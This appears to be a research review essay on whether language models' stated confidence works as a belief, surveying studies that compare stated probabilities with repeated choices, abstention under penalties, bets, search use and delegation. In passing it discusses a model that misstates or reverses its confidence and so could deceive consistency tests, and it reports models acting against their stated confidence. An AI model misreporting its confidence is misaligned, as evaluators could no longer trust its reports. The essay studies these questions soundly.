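In an extreme example, stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three short handwritten answers to a question about happiness. The models had to match them to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and state their confidence in each match. The teenager had written the most formal answer. Lee repeated the task in many separate sessions with the texts in different orders, so it is a repeated forced choice among three labels. The table covers the sessions in which the models were told nothing about where the texts came from.

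| Model | Mean stated confidence | Most common label for the teenager's text | Correct matches, all three texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | Age 17, in 33 of 36 sessions | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | Age 17, in 12 of 17 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | Age 17, in 20 of 40 | 63% |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | Age 28, in 22 of 42 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | Age 28, in 25 of 42 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | Age 28, in 25 of 42 | 23% |

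Claude Fable 5 was the most consistent and accurate model, but had the second-lowest confidence. DeepSeek V4 had the highest confidence, but gave its most common label for the teenager's text in only 60% of sessions. Each model's confidence varied fairly little, with a standard deviation of 5 to 13 points, so a confidence near 88 was better evidence that the answer came from DeepSeek or Gemini than that the match was right. Within single models, the correlation between confidence and correctness ranged from -0.27 for GPT-4o to 0.12 for Claude Fable 5.

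Lee presents this as a case study and warns against extending its figures to other texts. With only three texts, the hundreds of responses per model mostly repeat the same few judgements. The texts were also chosen because their style is misleading about age. Becoming more confident when the style points clearly to an age would normally help a model, but here it would make the model most confident when it is wrong.

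On ordinary questions, stated confidence can work much better, as it did for GPT-5.2 in Dai and Wang's tests. It can therefore help predict mistakes even if it mostly reflects the question. The tests don't show whether GPT-5.2's confidence also reflected anything specific to the model, since a good estimate of which questions are hard for everyone might have been enough.

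## When a stated probability can be treated as a belief

If a model states higher numbers for the options it picks more often, it is natural to say that it believes some things more firmly than others. The argument for saying so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model has a degree of belief that river A is longer.
2. The number it writes reports that degree of belief.
3. Its choices depend on the same degree of belief.
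4. So the stated number and the choice frequency should rise together.

A high rank correlation between stated confidence and repeated forced choices confirms the conclusion, but it supports the premises only if no other explanation accounts for it equally well. Both measures could simply reflect how hard a question appears to be for any model. Each premise also faces its own objections, many of them from Keeling and Street.

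### Whether the model has a degree of belief

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and disagree about what credences are. Mentalists think a credence is a real mental state that, together with what the agent wants, causes behaviour. Behaviourists, who are common in economics, treat a credence as a mathematical summary of the agent's choices. If an agent's preferences are consistent enough, we can describe it as maximising expected utility relative to some set of probabilities, whatever happens inside it.

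Keeling and Street argue that AI researchers usually mean the mentalist kind. Many researchers want models to report their own confidence honestly, and good calibration does not guarantee this, because a model could state accurate probabilities merely by imitating a well-calibrated person.

They consider it plausible that models have credences in this sense, but find the evidence inconclusive. A model's own statements are weak evidence, because training teaches it to write as people do, and people often write about how sure they are. Abilities such as navigating an environment described in text might depend on degrees of confidence, but they might also depend on statistical patterns in language. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. A probe that succeeds shows that the activations contain information about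 truth, but that information need not be a belief, and a true-or-false signal does not give a degree of confidence.

Since 2024, Kumaran and colleagues have changed Gemma's stated confidence by swapping activations between questions. This is better evidence of a graded internal quantity, but it concerns only the stated number, and a belief should also affect choices.

### Whether the number reports it

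A model that writes 85 might have written 70 or 95 on another attempt, and setting the temperature to zero only hides this variation. Keeling and Street conclude from the variation that a single stated number cannot directly reveal a credence, although many replies clustered around 95 might. This objection seems too strong if it is meant to dismiss single numbers. One reading from a bathroom scale with random errors is still evidence of a person's weight, and the average of several readings is better evidence.

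Systematic error is more serious because averaging cannot remove it. A model might write 95 by default every time, or give a plausible account of its decisions that does not match how it makes them.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that the reasons models give only partly match their choices. Four families of models, each tested in a reasoning and a non-reasoning setting, chose between two options described by four attributes, such as efficacy and safety for two drugs. The models also named the attribute that mattered most. A regression fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted its new choices 80.4% of the time, but the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time.

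Naming one of the four attributes at random would have matched 25% of the time, so the reports were informative. Some of the mismatch may also come from the regression, which only estimates what drives a choice. Even so, a model's choices can follow a regular pattern that its own account only partly describes.

### Whether choices depend on it

Keeling and Street's main objection to choice frequencies is that the user can change them. If a model has a credence, it presumably comes from the model's weights, but the frequency also depends on sampling settings such as temperature and top-p. Top-p restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, a model that would otherwise pick A 70% of the time picks it every time, because A alone exceeds the threshold, while a model that would pick A 55% of the time still does so.

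They suggest setting both temperature and top-p to 1, which preserves the probabilities the model learned in training. This answers the objection that the settings are arbitrary. The argument is less convincing for models that developers later trained with rewards for good answers, because always giving the most likely answer, however uncertain it is, may be the best way to earn those rewards.

The objection also matters less for ranks than for sizes, at least when a model answers immediately with one letter. In that case, temperature doesn't change the order of the items, and top-p mainly creates ties.

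A separate problem with forced choice is that it excludes replies other than the ones offered. Suppose a model, free to answer as it likes, would say "yes" with probability 0.56, "no" with 0.24 and "unsure" with 0.20. Considering only "yes" and "no" excludes "unsure" in the same way, and gives "yes" a probability of 0.56/0.80, or 0.7. Keeling and Street object to this kind of calculation because "unsure" and "probably" also express attitudes to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine them with the other answers into one number.

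Even with ideal settings, they see no established reason why choice frequencies should reflect credences. The argument also needs an explanation of why a believer who wants to be right would vary their choices at all.

### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

Interpretationism avoids the questions about inner states by defining belief through behaviour. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies the view to language models. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), held that a system we can predict well using this hypothesis is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". If this view is right, predictable agreement between a model's stated probabilities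 and its choices is part of what it means for the model to have a belief.

Agreement between a model's stated probabilities and its choices would not be enough to show that the probabilities are beliefs, because beliefs explain behaviour only in combination with desires. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a system's desires as the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs as the views that would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. A model that always picks A when asked whether A or B is longer might think A is longer and aim to be right, or think B is longer and aim to be wrong. They find suggestive evidence of beliefs and desires in how models behave in games, but conclude that it does not settle the question.

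Other philosophers have weaker or stronger requirements for belief. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to the systems we talk to, a term that leaves open whether they have real beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require an internal representation that meets four standards: it should be reasonably accurate, its probabilities should be coherent, it should work the same way across topics, and the model should use it when it acts.

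### What a nearly rational believer would do

From text alone, an evaluator can partly test whether a model uses its stated beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) works out what we should observe if an agent really held the probability it states and acted on it almost rationally.

Let $p$ be the agent's belief that A is longer, and suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The expected value of picking A is $p$, and that of picking B is $1-p$. A perfectly rational agent picks A whenever $p$ is above 0.5. Yamin and colleagues instead let the agent choose its probability $q$ of picking A to maximise

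$$q\,p + (1-q)(1-p) - C(q)$$

The function $C$ is a cost that makes the agent mix its choices. It can stand for random mistakes, unobserved preferences or a reluctance to depart from habit. A common choice for $C$, based on entropy, leads to

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2p-1)/s}}$$

where $s$ is the amount of noise in the agent's choices. This is the curve of the preference-strength model, with $2p-1$ as the strength. At $s = 0.83$, an agent that is 85% sure picks A 70% of the time, so the toy item's 85 and 0.7 could come from one belief.

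The evaluator does not need to know $C$ or what the agent values. Yamin and colleagues do require, however, that the value of an action can depend on the truth but not directly on the question. Otherwise, we could explain any behaviour without referring to beliefs, by saying that the agent values whatever it does on each question.

### Monotonicity and sufficiency

If a model's stated probability reflects a belief, its choices should be monotonic, meaning that they shift in only one direction as that probability rises. With two options, the model should pick A at least as often when it states a higher probability for A as when it states a lower one.

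With more than two options, a model may choose an intermediate one more often and then less often as the stated risk rises. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action $a$ a weight $d_a$ for how much better it is if the condition is present than if it is absent. A doctor might have three options: diagnose a disease (weight 1), defer the decision (0.5) or rule the disease out (0). If a model chooses them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time at one level of stated risk, the weighted average is 0.35. If the shares are 40%, 30% and 30% at the next level, it rises to 0.55. The average should never fall as the stated risk rises. A computer searches for the weights that best fit this prediction, so the evaluator does not have to guess them.

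Sufficiency means that, once we know the stated belief, the choice doesn't help us predict the truth any further. A believer's choices depend on the evidence only through the belief, so among items with the same belief, the agent is just as likely to choose A when A is longer as when it isn't. If its choices still help to predict the truth, the model has used information that its stated probability leaves out.

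In the following invented example, a model states one of three confidences for A, on 100 items each.

| Stated confidence in A | Items where A is longer | Picks A when A is longer | Picks A when B is longer | Overall frequency of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 80 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The stated numbers are perfectly calibrated and equal the overall choice frequencies, and the rank correlation across the three levels is 1. The model passes monotonicity but fails sufficiency, because its choices contain a good deal of information that the stated numbers leave out. Among items where it states 60%, A is longer in 60% of cases overall, but in 80% (0.48/0.60) of the cases where the model picks A and 30% (0.12/0.40) of those where it picks B.

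If each item's frequency equals the rate in its cell, the rank correlation over all 300 items is 0.75, because items with the same stated number have different frequencies. Hidden knowledge or random noise could cause this shortfall from 1, and the evaluator needs the true answers to tell which. Without an answer key, comparing stated numbers with choices can therefore test monotonicity but not sufficiency.

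Sufficiency is not enough by itself either, because a model that states random numbers and makes random choices satisfies it: its choices carry no information. Yamin and colleagues prove that black-box data on stated beliefs, choices and outcomes cannot test anything beyond the two conditions together unless the evaluator assumes something about what the model values. If both conditions hold, some nearly rational agent with the stated beliefs would produce exactly the same data.

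### The results on medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four diagnostic tasks, involving structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They used 200 cases per task and repeated each five times. The models were GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

One prompt described a patient and asked for the probability of the condition. A separate prompt asked whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. A model that said it could not decide counted as deferring.

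All 16 combinations of model and task failed sufficiency, because the action still carried measurable information about the diagnosis once the stated probability was known. Nine combinations showed strict monotonicity. Six were compatible with choices that never shifted the wrong way but sometimes failed to shift. One, Llama 4 Scout on fever, clearly violated monotonicity, though only by about 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale of the weighted average. No model showed strict monotonicity on diabetes.

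To see how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the probability alone, then from both the probability and the action. The table gives the average reduction in squared error from adding the action.

| Model | Reduction in error | 95% interval | Strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 2 of 4 tasks |
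| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | -4.8% to 15.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | -1.2% to 13.5% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 2 of 4, with 1 violation |

In the invented example, adding the choice would reduce the error by 25%. The average discrepancies for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 are small by comparison, but they were larger for heart disease, where adding the choice reduced the error by 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 18.4% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 22.4% for DeepSeek R1.

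The 16 failures may also be less decisive than they look. The reduction in error was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. To calculate it, the researchers kept all five repetitions of a patient together, so that no prediction drew on other repetitions of the same patient. They describe no such precaution for the information measure. Repetitions share a diagnosis and often an action, which could make diagnosis and action look more closely related than they are. It seems safe to say that the models' probabilities leave something out on heart disease, and that Llama's do so more generally, but the evidence is weaker for the other combinations.

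Recalibrating the probabilities did not help. This makes sense because sufficiency concerns which cases a model distinguishes, not the numbers it assigns them. If a model writes 70 both for patients it would diagnose and for patients it would not, changing every 70 to 55 still leaves both groups with the same number.

The researchers also tested whether the probabilities were stable and consistent with one another. Telling Llama that its estimates would be scored by squared error typically shifted its probabilities by 0.22, about twice their ordinary variation between repetitions. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the typical shift was 0.07, which was less than the ordinary variation.

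To be coherent, a model's overall probability for an event must also be a weighted average of its probabilities for the separate cases. If a model puts a patient's chance of diabetes at 30%, but at 20% if the patient smokes and 25% if not, no probability of smoking can reconcile the three numbers. All the models typically made larger errors of this kind than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here. A model, like a person, can act consistently on its stated beliefs even if they violate the laws of probability.

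### What passing does not prove

A model could pass both the sufficiency and monotonicity tests and still misstate its degrees of belief. If it always stated half its real degree of belief, for example, it would report 80% as 40%, but different degrees of belief would still get different numbers, in the same order.

The model could even state the opposite of what it believes, writing 20 when it is 80% sure. It would then choose A less often as its stated confidence in A rose, but its choices would still shift steadily in one direction. Since the tests assume nothing about what the model values, it would pass as an honest agent that prefers wrong answers.

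If we assume that the model wants to be right, we can detect the reversal but not the halving. Comparing the halved numbers with the truth would show that they are too low, but an honest model with poor judgement could produce the same numbers. Yamin and colleagues therefore describe passing the tests as closer to failing to refute the stated belief than to proving it, and note that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deceive the tests. A pass also applies only to the kind of cases tested, so good results on heart disease do not show that a model's stated confidence about rivers, or about pictures of idioms, guides its choices.

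### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

If a belief is whatever best predicts behaviour, one stated number and one kind of choice are a narrow basis for attributing a belief to a model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead asked nine models for 16 kinds of output about each case, with 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

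Three of the 16 outputs were judgements of probability: a number from 0 to 1, a choice among five probability ranges and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen a patient. The other 12 also set a threshold for saying yes, in one of three ways. For example, a model might be told to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, told that missing a case is twice as bad as a needless screening, or offered a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1. An agent that maximises its expected score should switch from no to yes at the same probability in all three cases.

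Smolin and Wilder treat belief as a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, with one value for each case. The stated probability varies around $z$. For yes-or-no decision $j$, the chance of a yes is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes}_j)}{1-P(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

with $\beta_j$ above zero, so that a yes always becomes more likely as $z$ rises. The constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ set the point at which the model tends to switch and how sharply it does so.

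The researchers estimated these constants from some cases. For each new case, they then inferred $z$ from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. If the answers were largely unrelated, no single $z$ could predict them.

For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or more flexible curves, did not detectably improve the predictions. The predictions for the most capable models remained accurate when the researchers estimated the constants from two domains and tested them on the third.

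They then inferred $z$ from the stated probability alone. For the best models, this kept over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers. If those answers ordered 90% of pairs correctly, the stated probability alone would order more than 86% correctly. For weak models, it kept much less.

This is the strongest evidence that a capable model's stated probability can be treated as a belief, at least on questions of this kind. But the tasks favour agreement. Unlike a question such as "Which river is longer?", four of the decisions told the model to act if the probability reached a given threshold. Every prompt also asked for reasoning before the answer. If a model estimates the probability in its reasoning and compares it with the threshold, its decision will naturally agree with its stated number.

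The switching points also show when the size of a stated probability can be trusted, as well as its rank relative to others. GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the probability that the instructions implied, however they were phrased. The smaller open models Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B switched further from it, and weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may still have degrees of belief but not hold them directly as probabilities, in which case their stated numbers indicate the direction of a belief better than its size.

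The study also reports much better results on sufficiency than those from the medical tasks. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5%, on a measure that would give about 18% for the invented example with three confidence levels. But the researchers conditioned on a $z$ inferred from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing, whereas Yamin and colleagues conditioned on one stated probability. A decision will add less information to a belief that was inferred partly from that decision. The two results are therefore compatible, and the low figure does not show that the stated probability is sufficient by itself.

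Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that someone who doubts that models have beliefs could accept all of these results. The hidden number might also mainly reflect how ill any capable model would judge the patient to be. That would not matter for predicting behaviour, but showing self-knowledge would still require the control with other models.

### Whether a belief belongs to the model or the conversation

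A model that reasons before it answers can reach different conclusions in different conversations, so it may not have one belief per question. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, each model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without having to settle on a number. The researchers then gave the model each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability in a fresh reply each time. This produced 750 stated probabilities per model and domain.

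Replies that shared reasoning were more alike than replies that shared only the case. Differences in reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in stated probabilities for a single case, and the other half arose after the reasoning was fixed.

In a second version, the model wrote 20 pieces of reasoning per case and answered all 16 questions after each one. Probabilities and decisions generally predicted each other better when both followed the same reasoning, but they still had some predictive value when they followed different reasoning about the same case. What we might call the model's belief therefore seems to persist partly across conversations and form partly within each one. Chalmers similarly argues that the quasi-agents we talk to are tied to individual conversations and are not the underlying model.

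An evaluator who compares a number from one conversation with a choice from another can make a model look inconsistent even if its numbers and choices agree within each conversation. For example, the model might write 95 for A in one conversation and pick B in another, where it reasoned differently.

The evaluator can avoid this by branching, which means having the model reason about the rivers once, without giving a number or choosing, and then copying that text into two new conversations. The evaluator asks for the number in one and the choice in the other. Repeating this with fresh reasoning shows how far the number and the choice agree when they follow the same reasoning, and how much both change when the reasoning is different. The reasoning must not state an answer, or both replies may simply repeat it. The method is also less reliable with models that always reason silently before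 replying, because each branch can then add its own hidden reasoning.

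## Choices with consequences: betting, abstaining and looking things up

In a bare forced choice, a wrong answer carries no penalty. To be right as often as possible, the model should pick river A whether its confidence that A is longer is 55% or 95%. If a mistake loses points and the model may decline to answer, it should answer only when its confidence is high enough, so the size of its confidence matters as well as how it ranks the options.

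### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a probability $c$ of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$c - \lambda(1-c) = c(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

This is at least zero when

$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 point, 0.91 for 10 points and 0.99 for 100. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the largest penalty at which the model should still answer, $c/(1-c)$. At the toy item's stated confidence of 85, this penalty is about 5.7 points, so the model should name river A when a mistake loses 5 points and abstain when it loses 10.

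*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) expresses the same rule using a threshold $\tau$ given in the prompt. A right answer earns $1-\tau$ and a wrong one loses $\tau$, so at a threshold of 0.85 the model gains 0.15 or loses 0.85. These values are the earlier points divided by $1+\lambda$, which makes scores comparable across penalties.

An invented example shows what the payoff adds. Three models differ only in when they answer. Each states confidences of 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95 on five items, and these percentages are its true chances of being right. When there is no penalty for a wrong choice, each model picks its favoured option more often the higher its stated confidence, so the rank correlation between the two is 1.

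| What the model does | Average score, $\lambda = 1$ | Average score, $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Answers every question | 0.50 | -1.75 |
| Follows the rule | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Answers only at 95, whatever the penalty | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The cost-free choices could not have told these models apart.

### Models that kept answering

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow this rule. They used a framework called RiskEval to ask ten models questions with penalties of up to 100 points. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They told the models the scoring but not the threshold, and asked for an answer and a numerical confidence in the same reply.

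Raising the penalty hardly changed the models' stated confidence or how often they abstained. The table shows five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more. The scores are divided by $1+\lambda$.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Decisions that fit the rule | Score from its own decisions | Score from applying the rule to its stated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
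| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | -0.54 | -0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | -0.69 | -0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | -0.52 | -0.17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | -0.61 | -0.03 |
| Qwen3 Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | -0.79 | -0.37 |

GPT-5-mini often answered although its average confidence was far below the 91% required at even the lowest of these penalties. When Wang and colleagues replaced its decisions with those the rule gives, using only the penalty and the model's stated confidence, the average loss fell from 0.54 to 0.09. The stated confidence was therefore informative enough to support better decisions, but the model's behaviour was unfaithful to it.

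However, abstaining on every question would have scored 0, which is better than the rule achieved for any of the ten models on this exam. Much of the improvement could come from stated confidence being too low to justify answering, even if it did not separate right answers from wrong ones. GPQA Diamond provides slightly better evidence, because the rule raised GPT-5-mini's score there from -0.18 to 0.007 at the same penalties. A positive score means that the answers kept by the rule were more accurate than the model's answers as a whole, though 0.007 is barely better than abstaining on every question.

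Following the rule does not guarantee a good score either. Qwen3 Next's decisions matched its stated confidence more often than any other model's in the table, but it had the worst score. Its stated confidence was so high that the rule often required it to answer questions it got wrong. With a penalty of 10, a model that always stated 99 and always answered would follow the rule perfectly.

The prompt may have encouraged answering, since it asked for the model's "best answer". Wang and colleagues also tried a version that told models to abstain if they were not confident enough, and it made almost no difference. But language models can respond to penalties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier study in which frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty rose, although they did not maximise their scores. They chose better when the researchers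 asked for the decision alone, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected value.

The points exist only in the prompt, and a model trained to be helpful may put more weight on giving the user an answer than on the score. Its stated number could then reflect its actual confidence even if it answers when abstaining would be expected to score better. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that a model's internal confidence may fit its decisions better than the number it writes.

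Under all these explanations, a high rank correlation on choices without penalties does not show that the model will abstain when mistakes are heavily penalised. An evaluator can instead apply the threshold outside the model, but this requires well-calibrated stated confidence. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence on GSM8K averaged 81%, although nearly all its answers were right. At high penalties, applying the threshold made it abstain so often that its score fell slightly, from 0.005 to 0.002.

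### Bets, searches and challenges from a user

A bet tests confidence against a price. Suppose a prediction market puts the probability of an event at $m$, and the model thinks it is $p$. If $p$ is above $m$, the model should bet on "yes". How much it should bet depends on its attitude to risk. A common rule, the Kelly criterion, stakes this share of the available money on "yes":

$$\frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

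With a market probability of 0.454 and a belief of 0.554, the stake is $18.30 out of $100.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models on 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small). They measured confidence both as a stated probability and as the token probability of a true-or-false answer. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the market odds and $100 to bet.

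Each model bet on the side its confidence implied at most 79% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Some, including the GPT models, bet against their own confidence more often than not. When the instructions called for bets that grow with the model's advantage, as in the Kelly criterion, most models' bets were further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been. The models were not betting at random, though, because they chose the same side about 90% of the time across two versions of the task with different attitudes to risk.

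In a practice version with a fair coin and clearly wrong odds, GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly, and only Gemma ever picked the wrong side, so arithmetic was not the main problem.

A better explanation for some of the mismatch is that the models changed their estimates before betting. The betting prompt showed the market odds and told the model to form its own estimate first. Moving an old estimate part of the way towards the market odds would not change which side to bet on. A model that starts at 0.70, sees odds of 0.50 and settles on 0.60 should still bet on "yes". But a completely new estimate can fall on the other side of the odds, especially if the old one was close to them. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the old estimate. Comparing it with the new one as well would have shown whether the model bet against its current estimate or had revised its estimate before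 betting.

In their second experiment, the researchers gave the same models 400 trivia questions and measured their confidence. In a new conversation, the models could either answer or use a search tool. The prompt described the tool as reliably correct and told the models to search only if they were unsure. The researchers sorted the questions into ten equal groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model answered without searching.

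Most of these correlations were moderately positive, but Mistral's was close to zero for stated confidence, and so was Llama's for token probability. The correlations are also imprecise, because with ten groups the 95% interval around a rank correlation of zero runs from about -0.63 to 0.63. Averaging within groups can make a weak relationship between single items look strong, as it did in Ni and colleagues' study.

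Finally, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models kept them. This experiment used token probability instead of stated confidence and, for the three open models, also the choice frequency of the original answer over 100 fresh attempts at $T = 1$. The correlation between choice frequency and keeping the answer, again over ten groups and averaged over four datasets, was 0.59 for Llama, 0.57 for Gemma and 0.68 for Mistral. The correlations for token probability varied much more, from 0.04 for Llama to 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.44.

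Repeated choices gave some indication of which answers a model would defend. The paper also reports an average consistency of 0.61 for repeated answers and 0.36 for stated confidence, but these averages come from different experiments, so they do not show which signal is better.

Telling the open models to add a percentage confidence to their original answers raised the correlation for repeated answers by 0.19 on average. Asking for confidence can therefore change the behaviour an evaluator is trying to predict, which is another reason to collect confidence and behaviour in separate conversations.

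A high rank correlation on plain questions may not hold when market odds, a search tool or a user who objects is added. Good calibration does not guarantee consistent action either. Across the experiments, the correlation between how well calibrated a model was and how consistently it acted averaged only 0.17, though with seven models this figure is very uncertain.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

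Kumaran, Daw and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to answer every question, and later saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

The main measure of confidence was the token probability of the original answer, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions. In a separate request, the researchers showed each model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten verbal confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

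GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its rescaled token probability was about 77%, and a 10-percentage-point increase in that probability made it about 12 points less likely to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention much better than the difficulty or wording of the question. The verbal classes helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for token probability.

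To test for a causal effect, the researchers altered Gemma's activations. They found the average difference in activations between questions with high and low confidence. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions lowered the abstention rate from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

This is strong evidence that the altered activations affect abstention, but less clear evidence that they represent confidence in the answer. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the pattern they added may have partly contained a tendency not to abstain. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to answering, but that shift is nearly the same as abstaining less often.

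In another test, the prompt told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but not at the right points. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately

$$1.80c - 97.6$$

where $c$ is the rescaled token probability in per cent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a threshold equal to $c$. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's was only 46%, so it abstained far too readily. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* mentions a similar result in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items although the threshold was only 10%. Some of this caution may reflect the measure, since the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence silently, and that rating could differ from its token probability.

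Gemma's results show how much a prompt's wording can matter. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers wrote 20 paraphrases of that prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. An evaluator who tried only the original prompt might have concluded that Gemma barely responds to thresholds.

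These results suggest that both kinds of confidence signal are related to decisions, which supports an evaluator who finds a high rank correlation. But they give no reason to trust the point at which the model switches from answering to abstaining.

### Commitment to an answer or correctness

A model's stated confidence can predict what it will do with an answer without being a good guide to whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared how well confidence predicts each. Eight models answered questions. In a separate request, each model saw its answer and rated how likely it was to be correct, using ten verbal classes. Four of the models also gave a number from 0 to 100. In another request, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to the user or abstain.

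The chance that an answer the model kept had higher confidence than one it withheld was, on average, 0.16 higher than the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. With token probability in place of confidence, the average difference was only 0.015 in the four models that did not reason first.

A model's stated confidence can predict whether it abstains better than it predicts whether its answer is correct, even if the number is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model gives its actual estimate of the chance that it is right, and abstains whenever that estimate is below 60%. The number would predict every decision to answer or abstain, but how well it predicted correctness would be limited by the model's knowledge.

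Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the models that did not reason first, the remainder of the verbal classes still predicted the decision (median 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence largely reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer. Activations in Gemma 4 are consistent with this. Just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, they predicted the later decision with a score of 0.94 but correctness with a score of only 0.66.

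The conclusion depends on token probability capturing most of the model's evidence about the answer. A sincere but mistaken belief could produce the same pattern, because a model that wrongly believes an answer is probably right will both state a high number and keep the answer. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence, so the results are compatible with models having beliefs that are often wrong.

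If stated confidence mainly tracks commitment to an answer, it should agree with repeated choices. An evaluator who finds a high rank correlation between the two can then use stated confidence to predict which answers the model will keep choosing, but has little reason to treat it as evidence that those answers are correct.

### Handing the question to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests whether models can act on their confidence without stating it. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right answers as possible. If the model has a probability $c$ of being right and the teammate is right at a rate $a$, the model should answer when $c$ is at least $a$. Someone who is 85% sure about the rivers should answer if the teammate is right 70% of the time, but delegate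 if the teammate is right 90% of the time.

Ackerman presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Before the game, the model receives the results of 50 earlier questions, which it can use to estimate how good the teammate is. The study tested 17 models, including GPT-5 without reasoning and Claude Opus 4.1, on scientific and factual questions.

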